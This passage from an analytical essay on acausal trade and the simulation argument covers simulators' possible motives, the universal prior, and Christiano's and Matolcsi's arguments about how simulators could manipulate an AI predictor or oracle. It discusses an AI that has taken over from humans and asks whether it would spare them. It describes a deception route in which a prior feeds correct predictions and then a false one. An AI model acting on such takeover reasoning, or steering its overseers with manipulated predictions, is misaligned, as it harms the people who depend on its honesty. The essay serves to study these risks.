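If the rescuers act from kindness, it is not clear that anyone on Earth can influence them. Matolcsi thinks that if we resolve to keep our side of the bargain when we win, this is evidence that others will do the same, so the decision that saves us is partly our own. Soares compares this to a child who watches a firefighter pull a woman from a burning building and says he would do the same if he were big and strong. The child and the firefighter may reason a little alike, but the child deserves almost none of the credit. Matolcsi accepts the comparison for aliens, or for a civilisation that separated from ours long ago. He rejects it for branches where the same people are alive, because their decisions should be fairly closely correlated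 with ours.

Matolcsi still wanted to run some simulations after conceding that an ideal maximiser doesn't need them and hearing Soares describe the scheme as a sale to aliens. He argued that an AI exploring its universe may eventually find no friendly aliens within reach. If it knows that successful civilisations also simulate young AIs, it has to consider that the buyers may be outside the universe it can see.

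## What a simulated world could reveal about who made it and why

An AI that suspects it has trading partners outside the universe it can observe has to infer what they want from evidence inside that universe. If the universe is a simulation, whoever made it decided what evidence the AI would find.

### The circularity objection

*Simulation Typology and Termination Risks* (Turchin, Batin and colleagues, 2019) attributes a simple form of this worry to Danila Medvedev, who raised it in 2003. If we live in a simulation, everything we know about computers and human nature comes from inside it, so we can't infer anything about the simulators, including whether we are their ancestors. The simulation argument then looks circular, because it relies on our observations of computing to conclude that those observations may be fake.

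Turchin and colleagues reply with a thought experiment in which someone meets an apparently omniscient alien who says, "You are dreaming." If the alien is real, it is telling the truth. If it isn't, the person is dreaming it. Either way the person is dreaming, even though nothing in a dream is reliable. Bostrom defends the simulation argument in a similar way. If we are in a simulation, the third of his three propositions is true. If we aren't, our evidence about computing is sound and the argument works as usual. So at least one of the three is true either way.

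Birch (2013), in *On the 'simulation argument' and selective scepticism*, objects that the simulation argument requires us to trust our evidence about the physical limits of computation while doubting other evidence we have. Someone who trusted all of it equally would also trust the evidence that they have a physical brain, and conclude that nobody is simulating them.

Even if Bostrom is right, an agent that wants to trade needs more, because learning that it is in a simulation doesn't tell it what the world outside is like. In *On whether we're living in a simulation*, Aaronson considers the case where the simulators live in a larger universe than ours, which would make them natives of that universe and not our descendants. He observes that the usual argument starts from a base reality the size of the universe we see and considers only the simulations inside it, when it should also consider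 universes that might be simulating ours. That would require a prior probability for each place we might occupy in a chain of simulations, and he doesn't have one.

A better reply for the purposes of trade starts from what our own civilisation would do. In Matolcsi's ten-planet scheme, if the AI is in base reality, its records of human behaviour are sound, and it can use them to estimate how often civilisations like ours succeed and what they would offer. If it is in a simulation, the records may be false, but it loses nothing it values by sparing a simulated planet. It therefore needs reliable records only in base reality, where it has something to lose.

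This works for simulators who resemble the people in the records, but not for their rivals, who could come from a completely different world and give the AI the same records. Suppose the AI estimates that there is one friendly simulation for every real takeover. With ten planets at stake on each side, it should spare the humans unless the rivals run more than nine simulations for every ten real takeovers. The AI can't learn that number from human history, so it needs an argument about why anyone would simulate a world like this.

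### Simulators who were never human

Turchin and colleagues drop Bostrom's focus on simulations run by descendants. In their "universal" version of the argument, either we live in a simulation, or simulations are absent or extremely rare throughout the universe. Even if humans died out and left no descendants to simulate us, aliens still could. People put dragons in computer games although no dragon ever lived, and a non-human civilisation might likewise simulate humans who never existed outside the simulation.

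A civilisation could simulate many possible species to try to solve the Fermi paradox, the puzzle of why nobody has seen any aliens in a universe with so many stars. It could record how many species destroy themselves and how many build powerful AI. Turchin and colleagues call this a Fermi simulation.

In *Our Reality*, Miller and Turchin (2025) propose that the simulator could be an AI expanding through space in pursuit of a goal as alien to us as making paperclips. It expects to meet other AIs and wants to know what they will be like, so that it can decide how heavily to arm itself and perhaps start trading with them before they meet. There are far fewer kinds of evolved mind than of possible AI, so it simulates evolved species to see what AIs they build. Tallinn (2012), in *Why Now?*, had already suggested that superintelligent AIs would simulate one another's origins so that they could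 communicate.

Turchin and colleagues' typology also sorts simulations by size, duration, level of detail and type of host. The hosts range from a dreaming human to a galaxy-sized AI, and some simulations might arise from random natural processes with no host. The researchers also guess how many simulations each of several purposes would take. Testing a new AI in a virtual world might take between ten and a few thousand. A plan like Nelson's, which has to make every dangerous AI doubt that it is in base reality, might take trillions. Bringing back the dead by simulating their lives might take only one.

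They tentatively conclude that the most likely simulation takes little computing power and is centred on a few observers. Its makers would have built it either to model the period around the creation of powerful AI, for science or entertainment, or to hold as large a share of all observers as possible.

Counting simulations can mislead, however, because they don't all contain the same number of conscious people. A simulation that brings back the dead needs everyone in it to be conscious. A Fermi simulation might need consciousness only in the people who could influence the outcome, such as those working to prevent global catastrophes. Turchin and colleagues estimate that there are about 1,000 such people. Everyone else could be a crude imitation. One simulation that brought back 8 billion people would contain as many conscious people as 8 million Fermi simulations. An ordinary person who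 knew they were conscious could rule out Fermi simulations of this kind. But one of the 1,000 couldn't, because they would have a conscious counterpart in each of the 8 million. An AI that has just taken over is in a similar position to the 1,000, because anyone who simulates the takeover has to simulate the AI in detail.

Turchin and colleagues also consider weighting each mind by the energy its computation uses. Simulations that use little energy would then count for less, though large numbers could make up for this. A billion simulated minds, each using a millionth of the energy of a brain, would together have a thousand times the weight of one brain.

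### What each motive predicts

In *How To Live In A Simulation* (2001), the economist Robin Hanson reasons by analogy with the simulations people make today. He expects our descendants to run some simulations for academic research, but perhaps the vast majority for stories and entertainment.

"How to Live in a Simulation", by Robin Hanson, describes a simulation of a party at the turn of the millennium, made so that someone from the future can attend. The simulation might last one night and contain only the people in the building and a few others visible from it. If the guest left to walk around the city, the computer might erase the partygoers and replace them with people on the street. The extras in a crowd could be very simple programs that only wiggle and mumble.

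A simulated partygoer who wanted to live longer should keep the guest amused and discourage anyone from leaving, and would have no reason to save for retirement. Nobody knows that they are at this party, but Hanson thinks many limited simulations favour the same behaviour. He advises people to live more for today, take part in pivotal events and stay interesting to the famous, since simulators who join in may prefer to play famous people.

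Hanson recommends entertaining the simulator by being dramatic, which could include being funny, violent or heroic. If this is a trade, it isn't an acausal one, because the simulator gets its entertainment directly from the simulated people and doesn't need anyone in base reality to comply. The advice also depends on the simulator's tastes. Hanson considers simulators who play God and reward praiseworthy lives, and someone who is violent to please an audience could anger such a simulator.

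In March 2001, Hal Finney responded to Hanson's essay by complaining that such speculation depends on what the simulators want, and he counted 21 uses of "if". Bostrom thinks Hanson's considerations may be sound as far as they go, but finds them weak and partly outweighed by others. Hanson himself accepts that we probably can't learn much about the specific reasons for our simulation.

We would expect different features in a simulated world depending on why it was made. The table combines Hanson's account of simulations run for entertainment with the purposes that Turchin and colleagues describe, and adds acausal trade.

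| Motive | Period simulated | Where the detail is | When the simulation ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| History | Any period that raises questions for historians | Wherever the historians' questions require it | When the question has an answer |
| Entertainment | Dramatic events and famous lives | Around the players and their favourite characters | When the players lose interest |
| Forecasting other civilisations | The run-up to powerful AI or a global catastrophe | Around the people who affect the outcome | Soon after the outcome is clear |
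| Acausal trade | The run-up to the time when a civilisation can commit itself to deals | Around whoever may end up in power | When their values and willingness to trade are clear |
| Bringing back the dead | The lifetimes of the people concerned | In every person's mind | After the people have moved to an afterlife |

Turchin and colleagues suggest that a simulation made for forecasting would cover about 150 years, from the start of the twentieth century to the arrival of self-improving AI. Robert Bradbury suggested a similar purpose in 2001, in reply to Hanson. The simulators might want to count the ways in which civilisations "crash and burn" at that point, and would then have to keep the simulation running until then.

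All of these simulators have reason to save computing power. Turchin and colleagues estimate that simulating every atom in the observable universe could take more than 10⁸⁰ operations a second, compared with 10¹⁵ to 10²⁰ for one human mind. A commenter on *Our Reality* thinks this counts against the forecasting motive. Engineers don't simulate an aeroplane molecule by molecule, and an AI that only wanted to know what kind of AI humans would build could use a much simpler model, perhaps with no conscious people in it. Miller and Turchin list this possibility among the ways they could be wrong. If a model without conscious people were good enough, an agent that knew it was conscious would have less reason to think it was in a forecast.

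### Selling what a simulation reveals

Tom Davidson claims in *If we're in a sim, it's being used for acausal trade* that traders would end up using any simulation of our period, whatever its original purpose, because its operators would sell them the results. Our period would interest traders because our civilisation seems almost able to commit itself permanently to deals. The buyers would be the operators' neighbours in the same universe, who would use the results to estimate what civilisations elsewhere are like.

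Suppose traders need results from 1,000 simulations of periods like ours, and entertainment companies have already run 900 that the traders could use. If the companies don't sell their results, the traders run 1,000 simulations of their own, and 53% of the resulting 1,900 are used for trade. If the companies do sell, the traders buy the 900 results and run only 100 more simulations, so all 1,000 are used for trade. Davidson's claim therefore depends on how many operators sell.

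One commenter replies that people produce information relevant to others far more often than they sell it. If only a tenth of the entertainment simulations' results were sold, the traders would buy 90 results and run 910 simulations themselves. The share of simulations used for trade would be 55%, hardly more than without a market. Davidson could answer that most unsold information is worth very little, whereas knowing what a whole civilisation will trade could be worth many planets, though the operators of the entertainment simulations would still need to know that the buyers existed.

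Entertainment may also bias the data. The operators might run an event ten times and continue from the most entertaining result. Suppose that a small cult seizes power in 10% of worlds like ours and that audiences love watching this. At least one of the ten attempts will usually produce it, so it will appear in 65% of the finished simulations instead of 10%. A trader who relied on these would prepare to deal with far too many cults. The operators could correct the error by including the discarded attempts, but the finished simulation alone would be worth less to traders. The commenter who made this objection adds that our actions would then matter less in any one entertainment simulation, presumably because fewer trades would depend on them.

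Entertainment or history simulations might also run too late for the information in them to be needed for trade, however accurate it was. Operators might run them so late in their universe's life that few resources remained within reach to trade with, or after everyone had already fixed their acausal deals.

Even if operators did sell it, buyers might want it for an ordinary bargain. Another commenter suggests that civilisations could use simulations to divide the gains from cooperation by Shapley values, which give each party its average contribution to what the group achieves. Miller and Turchin's expanding AI might similarly be preparing to negotiate with rivals it will actually meet.

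Traders might not concentrate on our period. If a species' long-term values followed mostly from its biology, traders could learn more by simulating its evolution and skipping its politics. Our period is worth simulating in detail if those values depend on who wins particular struggles, which seems plausible when a single AI could determine the outcome.

Davidson's title is therefore too strong, but these objections don't rule out a weaker claim. Some simulations made for other purposes would probably help traders too, so an agent can't rule out being observed by a trader just because its world looks like entertainment. It may then have to consider both the operator, who can reward it inside the simulation, and the buyer, who wants to trade with civilisations like its own.

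### A simulator's purpose and its values

If an agent could be sure that its world existed to gather information for trade, it would know that its simulators wanted to learn its civilisation's values, but it would know very little about the simulators' own values. Similarly, a company that surveys people about soap wants to sell soap, but respondents can't tell from the survey what the company's owners will buy with the profits.

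Suppose one trader wants octopuses to flourish and another wants rocks left unbroken. Both need to know what humans would offer in a trade, so both would run the same simulation. If an agent inside it initially thought the first trader was twice as likely as the second to be running it, looking at its world should not change that ratio.

A commenter on *Our Reality* makes the same criticism of Miller and Turchin's paperclip maximiser. Any AI that expects to meet rivals, even one that shares its makers' values, wants to know what they are like. So running a simulation to forecast this doesn't show that the simulator is indifferent to people.

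Miller and Turchin have separate evidence for indifference in the amount of suffering in the world. Many people would think it wrong to create such a world. Suppose kind and indifferent simulators are equally common, but kind ones run a hundredth as many simulations with suffering like ours. Someone in one of these simulations should then put the probability of a kind simulator at about 1%. However, Turchin and colleagues suggest that a kind simulator might switch off people's experience whenever pain became intense and give them false memories of it afterwards. Memories of terrible pain would then be weaker evidence of indifference than they seem. And an agent who knew that a simulator was indifferent to suffering would still not know what the simulator wanted.

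A simulator's purpose can suggest what we might offer it. One commenter on *Our Reality* proposes that humanity pause its work on AI, because a simulator waiting to see the result would have to keep the simulation running. But a delay uses more of the simulator's computing power, so the simulator might prefer to restart with a faster species. In *Dear Paperclip Maximizer, Please Don't Turn Off the Simulation*, Miller and Turchin simply ask the simulator to keep the simulation running. Another participant in the earlier discussion thinks our concern should be which conclusions the simulators draw from watching us, but admits that he doesn't know which ones to hope for if they are aliens.

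An agent that knows its simulator wants to trade can infer that its own behaviour may affect how the simulator treats civilisations like the agent's. If the simulator rewards generosity towards others in general, as in Davidson's proposal against free riding, the agent may not need to know the simulator's values. If the simulator rewards only service to its own goals, the agent still has to find out what they are, for example whether they concern octopuses or rocks.

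### Evidence that could separate the motives

Our position in history is the most obvious clue to the simulators' motives, but it doesn't distinguish well between them. Forecasters, historians, acausal traders and storytellers would all be interested in the arrival of powerful AI.

A person's place in the world is more informative about the simulators' purpose if they model only some people in detail. Miller and Turchin note that most people who play video games set in the past choose to be kings more often than peasants. A conscious person with an unexciting role should therefore be less confident of being in a simulation made for entertainment. They say this reasoning doesn't apply to Sam Altman or Elon Musk.

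The number of conscious people in each kind of simulation can easily outweigh evidence from what the simulated world is like. Suppose that 10% of conscious people in entertainment simulations have dull lives, compared with 90% in forecasting simulations. If the two kinds contain equally many conscious people, someone with a dull life is nine times as likely to be in a forecasting simulation as in an entertainment one. If entertainment simulations contain a hundred times as many, the same person is about eleven times as likely to be in an entertainment simulation.

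Miller and Turchin also argue that history lacks a satisfying plot, as one would expect if its makers were gathering data rather than telling a story. This would be evidence against a simulation made for an audience that watches all of history, but Hanson's guest watches only one party. A few exciting hours would be enough to entertain that guest, and the rest of history might be a roughly simulated background that nobody watches.

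Bostrom cites an argument by the philosopher Preston Greene that if people found experimental evidence that they were in a simulation, their history would diverge from that of people in base reality. A simulator who wanted to learn about real civilisations might then shut the simulation down, while one who ran it for entertainment might not mind. Philosophical argument about simulations carries less risk because people in base reality engage in it too, so two decades of it without a shutdown don't indicate which motive a simulator has. Turchin and colleagues also warn that if simulators did shut down most worlds that discussed the subject, only people in the surviving worlds would be there to notice.

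The pattern of errors in the simulation could be more revealing. Miller and Turchin predict that a forecaster would let errors appear where they didn't affect the AI that humans build. Someone at OpenAI would then be less likely to notice a real error than someone at a malaria charity. An entertainer would have no special reason to protect AI companies from errors. But Bostrom expects reports of errors even in base reality, because people hallucinate, misremember and lie. He also thinks advanced simulators could edit the memory of anyone who noticed a real error. So only a large difference between the two groups' reports would be much evidence of the simulator's purpose.

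The way the simulation ends seems to be the clearest test. Miller and Turchin predict that the simulation they describe will end or restart once humans either lose control to an AI or make sure they will never build one. But other simulators might stop at about the same time to save computing power, since a new AI would probably start running its own simulations. An AI deciding whether to spare the humans would also have to choose before it could observe the ending.

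The agent can get better evidence before then by studying why civilisations like its own run simulations. Turchin and colleagues count films, games and books as simulations, and observe that most present-day simulations are for entertainment. If people later ran detailed simulations of whole societies, the agent could learn from their records how many were for research and whether anyone sold the results to traders. This evidence would be sound if the agent were in base reality, where it loses something by complying.

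An AI that has just taken over can also consider what it would do itself. If it wants staples and finds that it would simulate other species in order to trade with their successors, it has some evidence that AIs with different goals would do so too.

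## Whether simplicity can rank the possible simulators

An AI that wants staples can learn something about similar AIs by asking what it would do in their place, but many possible simulators may be nothing like it. The AI can't treat all possible simulators as equally likely, because there are infinitely many and each would get a probability of zero. It needs a rule that favours some candidates before it has evidence about any of them. Occam's razor, the principle of preferring simpler hypotheses, might provide one, and computer scientists have a way of measuring simplicity.

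### The universal prior

In 1964 Ray Solomonoff proposed treating each hypothesis about a sequence of observations as a computer program that prints the sequence. A program of ℓ bits gets a weight of 2^(−ℓ), the chance of writing it by tossing a coin for every bit, so each extra bit halves the weight. The probability of a sequence is the total weight of all the programs whose output begins with it. To predict what follows 0101, an agent compares the total for 01010 with the total for 01011. These probabilities form the universal prior, also known as the Solomonoff prior.

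The weights let an agent give every simulator on an endless list a probability above zero, because they add up to no more than 1 as long as no program on the list is the beginning of another. Suppose the shortest program for one simulator's universe, including a pointer to the simulation inside it, is 100 bits long, and the shortest program for another's is 110. The first simulator then has 2¹⁰, or 1,024, times the weight of the second. If the first wants rocks left whole and the second wants them smashed, the second must offer 1,024 times as much to have the same influence on the agent.

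This measure of simplicity counts only a program's length, not its running time. A program that computes the whole history of a universe can be very short if the universe has simple laws and a simple beginning, even if it would take longer to run than our universe has existed.

### Which machine measures the length

The length of a program depends on the language. In *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign*, Mark Xu (2020) invents a version of Python in which the programmer has to type every letter outside quotation marks ten times. This makes most programs much longer. But one command runs any text in quotation marks as ordinary Python, so the shortest way to write almost any program is to type that command and put the ordinary Python version in quotation marks.

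The computer or language used to measure a program's length is called the reference machine. On a different reference machine, the 100-bit program might take 115 bits and the 110-bit program 105. The second program is now 10 bits shorter than the first, so the odds are 1,024 to 1 in favour of the simulator who wants rocks smashed. The agent should then do the opposite of what it planned, although it has learned nothing about either simulator.

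Such shifts are limited, because any universal machine can run an emulator of any other. By the invariance theorem, the length of a program on two machines can't differ by more than the length of the emulator. This limit can still be large, since an emulator of 1,000 bits allows the weight of a hypothesis to change by a factor of 2¹⁰⁰⁰. Xu gives several program lengths for Conway's Game of Life, a simulated world in which the cells of a grid live or die according to how many live neighbours they have. The rules take 6, 32, 39 or 96 bytes, depending on the machine. The difference between the shortest and the longest is 720 bits, which changes the weight by a factor with 217 digits. Sterkenburg (2026) notes in *Solomonoff Induction* that, for any given sequence, a free choice of machines can make the difference in length "literally anything".

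The usual defence of the universal prior is that agents with different reference machines will almost surely come to agree as they collect more data. Neth (2022), in *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction*, objects that no algorithm can calculate the prior, and that the approximations a computer can calculate don't always converge. He also points out that agreement in the long run doesn't help in the short run. Suppose all the emeralds observed so far are green. They are also all "grue", a word the philosopher Nelson Goodman invented for things that are green if someone has already observed them and blue otherwise. On a machine with "grue" among its basic terms, the hypothesis that the next emerald will be blue can be shorter than the hypothesis that it will be green.

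A simulator's offer resembles "grue" because it implies ordinary physics until the agent chooses and something else afterwards. Two simulators who reward opposite acts can give the agent identical observations until it chooses. Those observations can't change the odds between the two simulators, so the odds will still be 1,024 to 1 when the agent has to act, in favour of whichever simulator the reference machine made more probable.

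The choice of reference machine can also affect how an agent behaves. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) describes cases in which an unlucky or malicious choice drastically misdirects AIXI, a theoretical agent that uses the universal prior to choose its actions.

Sterkenburg doubts that the mathematics supports Occam's razor at all. An agent that uses the universal prior, which favors short programs, will eventually predict any computable pattern well. But the proof requires only that every computable hypothesis starts with some weight. It would work equally well if the 110-bit hypothesis started with more weight than the 100-bit one. So the guarantee gives the agent no reason to think that simpler simulators are more likely.

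### Christiano's argument

In 2016 Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, argued that agents in simple universes could use the universal prior to influence anyone who relied on it. The argument has six steps, which Xu's essay explains in detail.

1. Someone uses the universal prior to make a prediction, and will base an important decision on it.
2. Many programs print the observations that this person has made so far. Some simulate the person's own universe and read off what happens at one place in it. Others simulate a different universe, whose inhabitants are simulating this one.
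3. The program for that other universe can be very short. If life evolves there, it may spread and gain control of most of its surroundings. Its scientists discover how simple their physics is, and realise that their universe has a large weight in other people's priors.
4. They look for a place that a short program would read its output from. In the Game of Life, it might be a cell close to those that were alive at the start.
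5. They work out where people are using the prior for important decisions, and write those people's observations at the chosen place. The program that runs their universe and reads that place now makes correct predictions.
6. When an important decision comes, they write a false continuation that leads the decision-maker to serve their values.

Xu argues that a program can predict correctly and then deceive without needing extra instructions, which would lower its weight. The program's inhabitants decide to deceive, so the deception doesn't have to be written into the program and adds no bits.

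Xu estimates that a suitable Game of Life universe might take about 16 bytes to describe, including the rules, a starting pattern on an eight-by-eight grid and a place to read from, though he allows for anything from 10 to 1,000 bytes. He thinks it would take at least a million bytes to describe the situation of someone making an important decision with a particular version of the prior. A program that simulates the person's own universe has to single out that situation from everything else in it. Simulators in the other universe are already looking for such situations, so a program that simulates them needs less information to pick one out. Xu guesses that only one universe in a million to one in a billion uses a reference machine that suits the simulators, and that one decision in a thousand is important. By ignoring the rest, they can give each remaining target between a billion and a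 trillion times as much weight, an advantage of 30 to 40 bits.

In a later discussion, *Response to what does the universal prior actually look like*, Christiano describes the simulators' point of view. They find that their physics can be described by a Turing machine, a simple theoretical computer, with only 22 states. Perhaps one civilisation in a million uses such machines to define simplicity, so they take this as a sign that they may be inside somebody's calculation. They spend a tiny fraction of their resources on influencing that calculation and never learn whether it worked. Even if such a civilisation has only a 1% chance of trying this, its weight falls by less than 7 bits.

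If simulators want different things, their efforts could cancel out. Xu thinks one simple universe may hold most of the influence over any given decision, because a universe's weight falls so quickly as its program gets longer. But there are more long programs than short ones. A universe with a 100-bit program has 1,024 times the weight of one with a 110-bit program, so 1,024 rivals of that length would together match it, and there could be far more. Xu adds that even if a hundred universes had equal weight, their simulators wouldn't have to give up. Those in each universe could try to exert influence with a probability of 1%, or they could all trade acausally and push in an agreed direction.

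### Matolcsi's argument from counting simulations

In *"The Solomonoff Prior is Malign" is a special case of a simpler argument*, Matolcsi (2024) thinks the universal prior isn't essential here. He imagines that humanity has built an Oracle, a superintelligent AI that only makes honest predictions. When a neighbouring alien civilisation demands territory, the humans ask the Oracle whether their president will be satisfied in ten years if they fight, and whether he will be if they give in. By ordinary reasoning, they would win the war and be glad they had fought.

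But the Oracle notices that simulating an Oracle alone with this question would take little compute. There might be millions of such simulations for every real decision, and a natural reason to run them is to influence Oracles in base reality. The Oracle finds that the aliens' values are more common than human values among the civilisations likely to exist and run these simulations. These simulators would show it a satisfied president if it recommended giving in, and a dissatisfied one if it recommended war. Since it is probably in one of their simulations, it honestly predicts that giving in will bring approval. The humans follow its advice and lose their planets.

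In this argument, the most likely simulators are those who run the most simulations, so they have a lot of computing power and want to influence other universes. The universal prior can favour a different group, whose universe has a short description and who put the simulation somewhere easy to describe. They may need to run only one. Running a trillion simulations in a list adds little weight if nothing else changes, because specifying one of them takes about 40 bits, which divides the weight of each by about a trillion. The two groups may want different things, so which group the agent serves may depend on the method it chooses.

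Matolcsi regards the two arguments as the same apart from the measure they use. Counting moments of experience fails in an infinite universe, and one alternative is to give a moment more weight the shorter the description needed to specify its universe and then its location there. He finds weighting by location very odd. A friend who accepts it told him that creating the hottest object in the known universe must have been good for our souls, because experiences near such a distinctive event are easier to specify.

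Matolcsi blames the Oracle's advice mainly on the humans' decision to ask for probabilities. The choice between war and surrender matters much more in base reality, where it settles the fate of many planets, than in a small simulation. He thinks he is probably in a simulation whenever he writes about simulations, but he still acts almost as if he were in base reality. He gives a decent chance to seeing a message in the sky that thanks him for his work, but he would refuse a $100 bet on it because the money would be worthless if he won. An agent that uses the condition qR > (1 − q)c already takes the stakes into account.

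The story contains little about how an ordinary agent could guess the simulators' values. The Oracle does it with "vast predictive power", and Matolcsi remarks that it could have reached the opposite answer. He does suggest that all possible simulators would want us to hand power to an AI that estimates the distribution of their values and serves it. But simulators who want humans to stay in charge would lose by this, and so might any whose values get only a tiny share of the AI's attention.

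### Doubts about the argument

In August 2024 a forum participant asked whether they had misunderstood Christiano's argument or found a problem that its critics had overlooked. They suspected that the argument fails because no computer can calculate the universal prior, so agents in a computable universe can't simulate anyone who really uses it. They can only simulate people who use an approximation, and a practical approximation would penalise slow programs. A program that must run until life evolves, conquers its universe and simulates others is extremely slow. The agents could therefore influence only the universal prior itself, which nobody uses. A commenter replied that rough knowledge may be enough, just as an expert on a government panel can guess how to sound more convincing than the other experts without building a copy of the government.

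The reply shows that the agents could understand an approximation, but not that they would have much weight in it. Xu discusses the speed prior, which penalizes a program by the logarithm of its running time, one bit for each doubling. Turchin and colleagues estimated that simulating the observable universe atom by atom for one second would take 10⁸⁰ operations, which would add about 266 bits to the penalty. Using the speed prior in a trade would therefore produce yet another ranking of simulators, in which those who run small, crude simulations move up.

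Another criticism is that nobody has calculated the lengths in question. One commenter on Matolcsi's essay rejects his argument and Christiano's because intuitive estimates of a hypothesis's complexity so easily go wrong. The dispute between Christiano and Michael Cohen in *Response to what does the universal prior actually look like* supports this criticism. Cohen listed what would have to happen for simulators to take over a prediction and guessed how many bits each item would take. He compared the total with the length of a program that singles out important predictions without involving any simulators.

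| What the program has to specify | Cohen's best guess (bits) | His range (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| Agents with goals emerge | 18 | 10–50 |
| The program's output has not begun before then | 18 | 10–30 |
| The agents guess correctly which output they can control | 40 | 18–150 |
| They decide to target important predictions | 15 | 8–35 |
| They decide to deceive | 5 | 1–12 |
| Total with simulators | 96 | 47–277 |
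| Direct program without simulators | 30 | 18–100 |

On Cohen's best guesses, the direct program is 66 bits shorter and has about 7 × 10¹⁹ times the weight. But if every item in the program with simulators took its lowest value and the direct program took its highest, the simulators would be ahead by 53 bits. During the discussion, Cohen lowered his guess for the third item from 40 bits to 25, which made the simulators about 33,000 times as likely as before. Christiano thought throughout that the comparison overwhelmingly favoured the simulators, so the two disagreed about which program is shorter.

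Cole Wyeth was sceptical for a different reason. He believed that if the universal prior gives a high probability to being in a simulation, then so should we, and nobody has tricked us. *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument* (Wyeth 2025) explains why he now takes the argument more seriously. The hypotheses in the universal prior describe a sequence of observations without assuming that anything in the world is doing the predicting. The observations might therefore come from inside a star or a cloud of dust as easily as from a robot's camera. A hypothesis that describes only the laws of our universe needs additional bits to point to the robot. A rival hypothesis describes a simple universe, which Wyeth calls Adversaria, whose inhabitants simulate only decision-makers. It needs far fewer additional bits because it has already ruled out places like stars and dust clouds.

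We already know that anything making predictions about our universe is part of it, so it seems wrong to give Adversaria credit for explaining this. Wyeth compares the mistake to the argument "I think, therefore God exists". Someone making that argument is surprised to be a thinking being instead of a rock, and concludes that another thinking being must have wanted them to exist.

Wyeth still has many reservations. He doesn't know whether the laws of Adversaria would take fewer bits than the pointer they replace. Life would probably have to evolve there quickly, since a very late moment may take too many bits to specify. Its inhabitants would need a lot of computing power and a strong interest in other mathematical universes, and they might have to coordinate with other simulators. Adversaria also loses weight whenever an important moment passes without an intervention. Wei Dai argued that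 simulators could avoid this loss by stopping each simulation soon after they intervened and starting another from the latest untouched point. Wyeth replies that moments simple enough to single out must eventually become rare, though the fear of intervention could influence people for many years. He guesses that the prior probably isn't malign in practice.

A commenter on Wyeth's essay points out that a mistaken prior can lead to a bad trade even without deliberate deception. Suppose an AI considering the ten-planet offer should put its probability of being in the simulation at 0.1%, but its prior favours the simulators' universe by ten bits too many. This multiplies the odds by 1,024 and raises the probability to about 51%. The AI then expects to gain 4.6 planets by complying, when it should expect to lose almost one. Wyeth answers that the AI would learn from a broken promise, but the commenter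 notes that by then it may have done something it can't undo.

### What a short description says about values

Suppose an agent has settled on a reference machine and identified the simplest universe that could be simulating it. The program for that universe doesn't directly specify what its inhabitants want. Xu's 16 bytes cover the rules, the starting pattern and the place to read from, and the inhabitants' values appear only as the program runs. If the universe is deterministic, the program determines those values, but the agent might have to run it until life evolved to discover them. Changing one bit could produce completely different creatures, so a universe whose inhabitants love octopuses could have a program of the same length as one whose inhabitants smash rocks.

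One universe may also contain many civilisations. If a thousand of them simulate the agent, specifying one takes about ten more bits, unless some are easier to specify than others. Identifying a universe therefore doesn't identify a trading partner, and the agent still has to ask how values vary among that universe's inhabitants.

A commenter on Wyeth's essay thinks the argument fails at this point because the hypothesis that we are in some simulation fits any observation, so we can't use it to infer what the simulators value. Wyeth replies that if there were only one universe like Adversaria, the prior would predict its values, though they might be very hard to work out. If there were several, their values might have enough in common to push in the same direction. A reviewer of Xu's essay similarly imagines a science of "metacosmology", which would study the simple universes that produce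 intelligent life and the kinds of minds that live in them. The reviewer concedes that even a superior mind couldn't predict any one universe in much detail, but thinks it could estimate some averages.

Knowing the simulators' average goals might be enough for a trade, as it was for the human winners who sampled the goals of victorious AIs. But the human winners could repeat a process they understood, while a metacosmologist has to estimate what evolution produces under every simple set of physical laws, and then what happens when those species build AIs. A metacosmologist can more easily infer that the simulators have spread widely, understand their own physics and care about other universes, because they could hardly influence the prior otherwise, but simulators with all these traits could still want rocks either left whole or smashed.

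### Whether short demands deserve more weight

The simplicity of a demand doesn't show how much weight to give the simulators who make it. "Be kind to everyone weaker" is shorter than a list of protected species, but that doesn't mean more simulators want it. The universal prior weights whole programs, and a value that evolves adds nothing to the length of its universe's program. If kindness evolves in one simple universe and a complicated code of honour in another, their relative weight depends on the two universes, not on how many words it takes to state each value.

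A goal's length matters more when an AI's makers write the goal by hand, since short goals are easier to write. This would favour demands like calculating the digits of π, Bostrom's example, over demands for kindness, which nobody knows how to program. AIs that acquire their goals through training may end up with goals that nobody could write down.

Opposite demands also have similar lengths. If a language has a basic word for "spare" and expresses "kill" as "not spare", using one extra bit, the demand to spare humans has twice the weight of the demand to kill them. If every simulator makes one of these two demands, then with the figures used earlier (q of 1/2, a reward or penalty of 10 and a cost of 1), sparing humans brings an expected gain of about 1.2. In a language where "kill" is the basic word, sparing them brings an expected loss of about 2.2.

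A demand can also be shorter if it refers to the agent's surroundings. Defining humans from scratch takes a great deal of biology, but an AI on Earth can understand "the beings who built you". This helps if the agent already knows that simulators want something done about a particular thing in its world. It doesn't help the agent work out which thing, because a reference to the rocks around it can be just as short.

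A better reason to favour short demands is that simulators who want to trade need agents in base reality to guess what they want. A simulator with a long and peculiar demand can expect little compliance, so it has less reason to offer a reward. Short demands could then be more common among simulators who reward agents than among simulators in general. They would serve as Schelling points, but only if both sides consider the same demands short. The agent would also have to choose among many short demands, some of which conflict.

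### What would settle the ranking

Someone would have to justify a particular reference machine, or show that the choice of machine doesn't change what the agent should do. The agent could treat every reasonable machine as one of the weightings in Greaves's account of imprecise probabilities, and comply if an act's supporters had a large enough lead on all of them. In the rocks example, those who want the rocks whole lead by almost 100 percentage points on one machine and trail by almost 100 on the other. The order would be secure only if the difference in length were too large for the emulators to reverse.

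Programmers could replace some of the guesses by writing the shortest programs they can find for several simple universes and for ways of reading data from them, on a variety of machines. They could then check whether Cohen's margin of 66 bits keeps its sign. This would give only upper limits on the shortest program lengths, because there is no general method for proving that a program is the shortest possible, but it would still be better evidence than intuition.

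To learn about values, researchers would have to run many simple universes until agents with goals appeared, and then compare those goals. Xu's suggestion that an eight-by-eight starting pattern could lead to intelligent life is only a guess. If agents in very different universes wanted some of the same things, the exact weights would hardly matter, because every reasonable choice of reference machine would lead to the same act. If their goals had nothing in common, even a perfect measure of simplicity could at best identify a simulator, and the agent still couldn't guess what that simulator wanted.

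## Which decision theories allow the trade, and why either side would keep it

Even an agent that knew what its simulator wanted would need a reason to provide it, and the simulator would need a reason to give something in return. CDT, EDT and UDT are largely the same on the agent's reason but differ on the simulator's.

### The agent's reason to comply

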